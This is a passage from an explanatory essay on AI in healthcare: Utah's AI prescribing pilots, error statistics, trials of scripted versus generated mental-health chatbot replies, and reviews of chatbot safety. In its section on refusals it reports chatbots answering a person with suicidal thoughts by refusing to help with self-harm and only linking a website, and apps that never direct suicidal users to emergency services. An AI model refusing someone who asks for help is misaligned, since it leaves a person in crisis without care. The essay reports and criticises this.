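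The first 500 patients may not reveal a rare mistake. If each patient gets one prescription and the app makes a certain dangerous mistake once in 1,000 prescriptions, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10% in the first 100 prescriptions (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) and 39% in the first 500. The app would probably reach the last stage with the fault undiscovered, and a 10% sample would then miss nine of every ten occurrences unless somebody reported them. That may be tolerable for a cream that dries the skin but not for a drug that can stop the heart, and no plausible pilot would be large enough to change that. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy similarly says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

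The 95% figure also needs careful interpretation. Two competent physicians may prefer different creams, so some disagreement is harmless. Agreement can be misleading because a physician who sees the app's choice before forming an opinion may go along with it, especially if the app has often been right. The figure would be more trustworthy if physicians prescribed for some patients without seeing the app's choice.

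Utah's earlier pilots, in which software renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written, use other thresholds. Legion Health's software has to agree with a physician in more than 98% of its first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Another company, Doctronic, originally needed the state's approval and 250 filled prescriptions in total before it could send renewals without prior review. The state now requires 250 in each group of medicines. This test is much better, because correct renewals of one kind of drug are weak evidence that the software will handle another correctly. An organisation that loosens review of an assistant's answers should likewise loosen it topic by topic.

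The head of the American Medical Association said that AI shouldn't practise medicine on its own and doubted that it could meet the standards expected of people. Utah's medical licensing board had warned that the Doctronic pilot put residents at risk. The state kept the pilot running but removed two drugs from the pilot's list. HealthDay reports that Nolla met the board before launching and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

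The list may also grow. TechTarget quotes Michelle Mello of Stanford on "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted system without the scrutiny it first faced. Nolla's chief medical advisor told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that he hopes to treat patients from the age of 13 and that the company is exploring birth control. Either addition would be acceptable if it started again at the first stage, but relying on the trust earned with acne cream would repeat the mistake that Utah corrected with Doctronic.

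### Scripted and generated replies compared

Few studies have directly compared pre-written answers with generated ones on a sensitive subject. The closest is a trial by Woebot Health, whose app guides people through exercises for low mood and anxiety. In 2023, the trial randomly assigned 160 adults to use either a rules-based version of the app or one with generated replies for two weeks (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025, *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*).

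The groups reported almost equal satisfaction and an equally strong bond with the app, but they differed most in how accurately it restated their problems. Users confirmed that the restatement was right 98% of the time with generated replies and 69% of the time with the scripted replies of the rules-based version.

The generated replies were also safe by the company's own test. Its staff read all 2,207 of them and found none that gave medical advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. They found four undesirable replies. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had written in Spanish. The fourth told someone with a hangover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". A reviewer would probably not have approved that sentence for a library, but it broke none of the rules. Even with no violations in 2,207 replies, the true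 rate could still be as high as about 1 in 740, or about 1,350 violations per million replies.

The trial did not compare the two groups on the most dangerous messages, because both received the same response. A classifier screened everything users typed, and any message that suggested an intent to harm oneself or others led to a page of helplines and never reached the language model. The company had also excluded anyone with a recent suicide attempt or a suicide plan. The trial is therefore good evidence for using generated text in ordinary conversation and a fixed response in a crisis, but not for letting a model handle the crisis. The models were also far weaker than today's, and the company was testing its own product.

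Larger reviews don't settle which kind works better. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies of chatbots for people with low mood or anxiety. Rule-based chatbots reduced depression slightly, by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.51). The estimate for language models was 0.41, but its interval ran from −0.73 to 1.55, so they might help a great deal or do harm. Most of the evidence also came from separate studies with different users, and the review excluded people at risk of suicide.

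*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review of 11 studies, does cover that group. It concludes that safety depends mainly on whether clinicians designed the chatbot for the purpose, and much less on the underlying technology. This is plausible, since a script written by an untrained person can be as bad as anything a model generates.

### Answers that are old, unsuitable or missing

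An approved answer can become wrong even if nobody edits it. If a library holds 500 answers and each has a 10% chance of going out of date in a given year, about 50 will. If owners check every answer once a year, a newly outdated one stays in use for six months on average, so about 25 answers are wrong at any moment. Checking every three months would cut that to about 6, but require 2,000 checks a year instead of 500. It takes less work to link each answer to its source, so that a change in the fasting policy alerts the owner at once, and to keep the expiry date for changes that nobody reported.

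Generating replies from current leaflets avoids part of this problem, because staff have to update only the leaflets. A stale library answer also does more damage than an occasional model error, since everyone who asks gets the same wrong text, but the hospital can correct it for everyone with one edit.

Other answers are correct in general but wrong for the person who asked. The hospital's standard fasting advice could be dangerous for a patient who takes insulin, and she may not think to mention the insulin. The assistant can ask a few fixed questions before it chooses an answer and send anyone outside the approved group to a nurse, as Utah's hard stops do. This makes the service slower and more rigid. Users of QuitBot, a chatbot for people giving up smoking, complained that they couldn't ask questions in their own words, according to *Engaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based chatbots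 in digital health*, a 2026 review. The review still counts QuitBot as effective, based on a randomised trial.

Refusing to answer is sometimes the worst response. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put questions about suicide to five widely used models in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. About 70% of 30,000 responses answered the question. The other 30% included both appropriate refusals to describe a method and failures to help someone who asked for help. One response to a user who reported suicidal thoughts and asked for advice began by apologizing that it could not help with requests related to self-harm, then pointed to a website. Another response to the same question gave telephone numbers to call immediately.

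Blocking the whole topic treats both kinds of question alike. An approved answer would be better for the plea for help, because it is easy to foresee and clinicians largely know what a first reply should contain, though recognising the plea is hard. The 2026 review of suicide risk assessment cites a test in which 48% of commercial chatbot apps never directed suicidal users to emergency services.

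A fixed message with a phone number may not be enough either, since a person in distress may not call. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, another 2026 review, found that some chatbots offered only such a message and others had no way to identify a crisis. It describes having trained staff review conversations as ideal. A hospital has nurses on duty who could take over the conversation, but a small company with a general-purpose assistant usually has nobody. Such a company should at least put the emergency number in the first line of its fallback message and test whether the message appears when someone describes a crisis indirectly.
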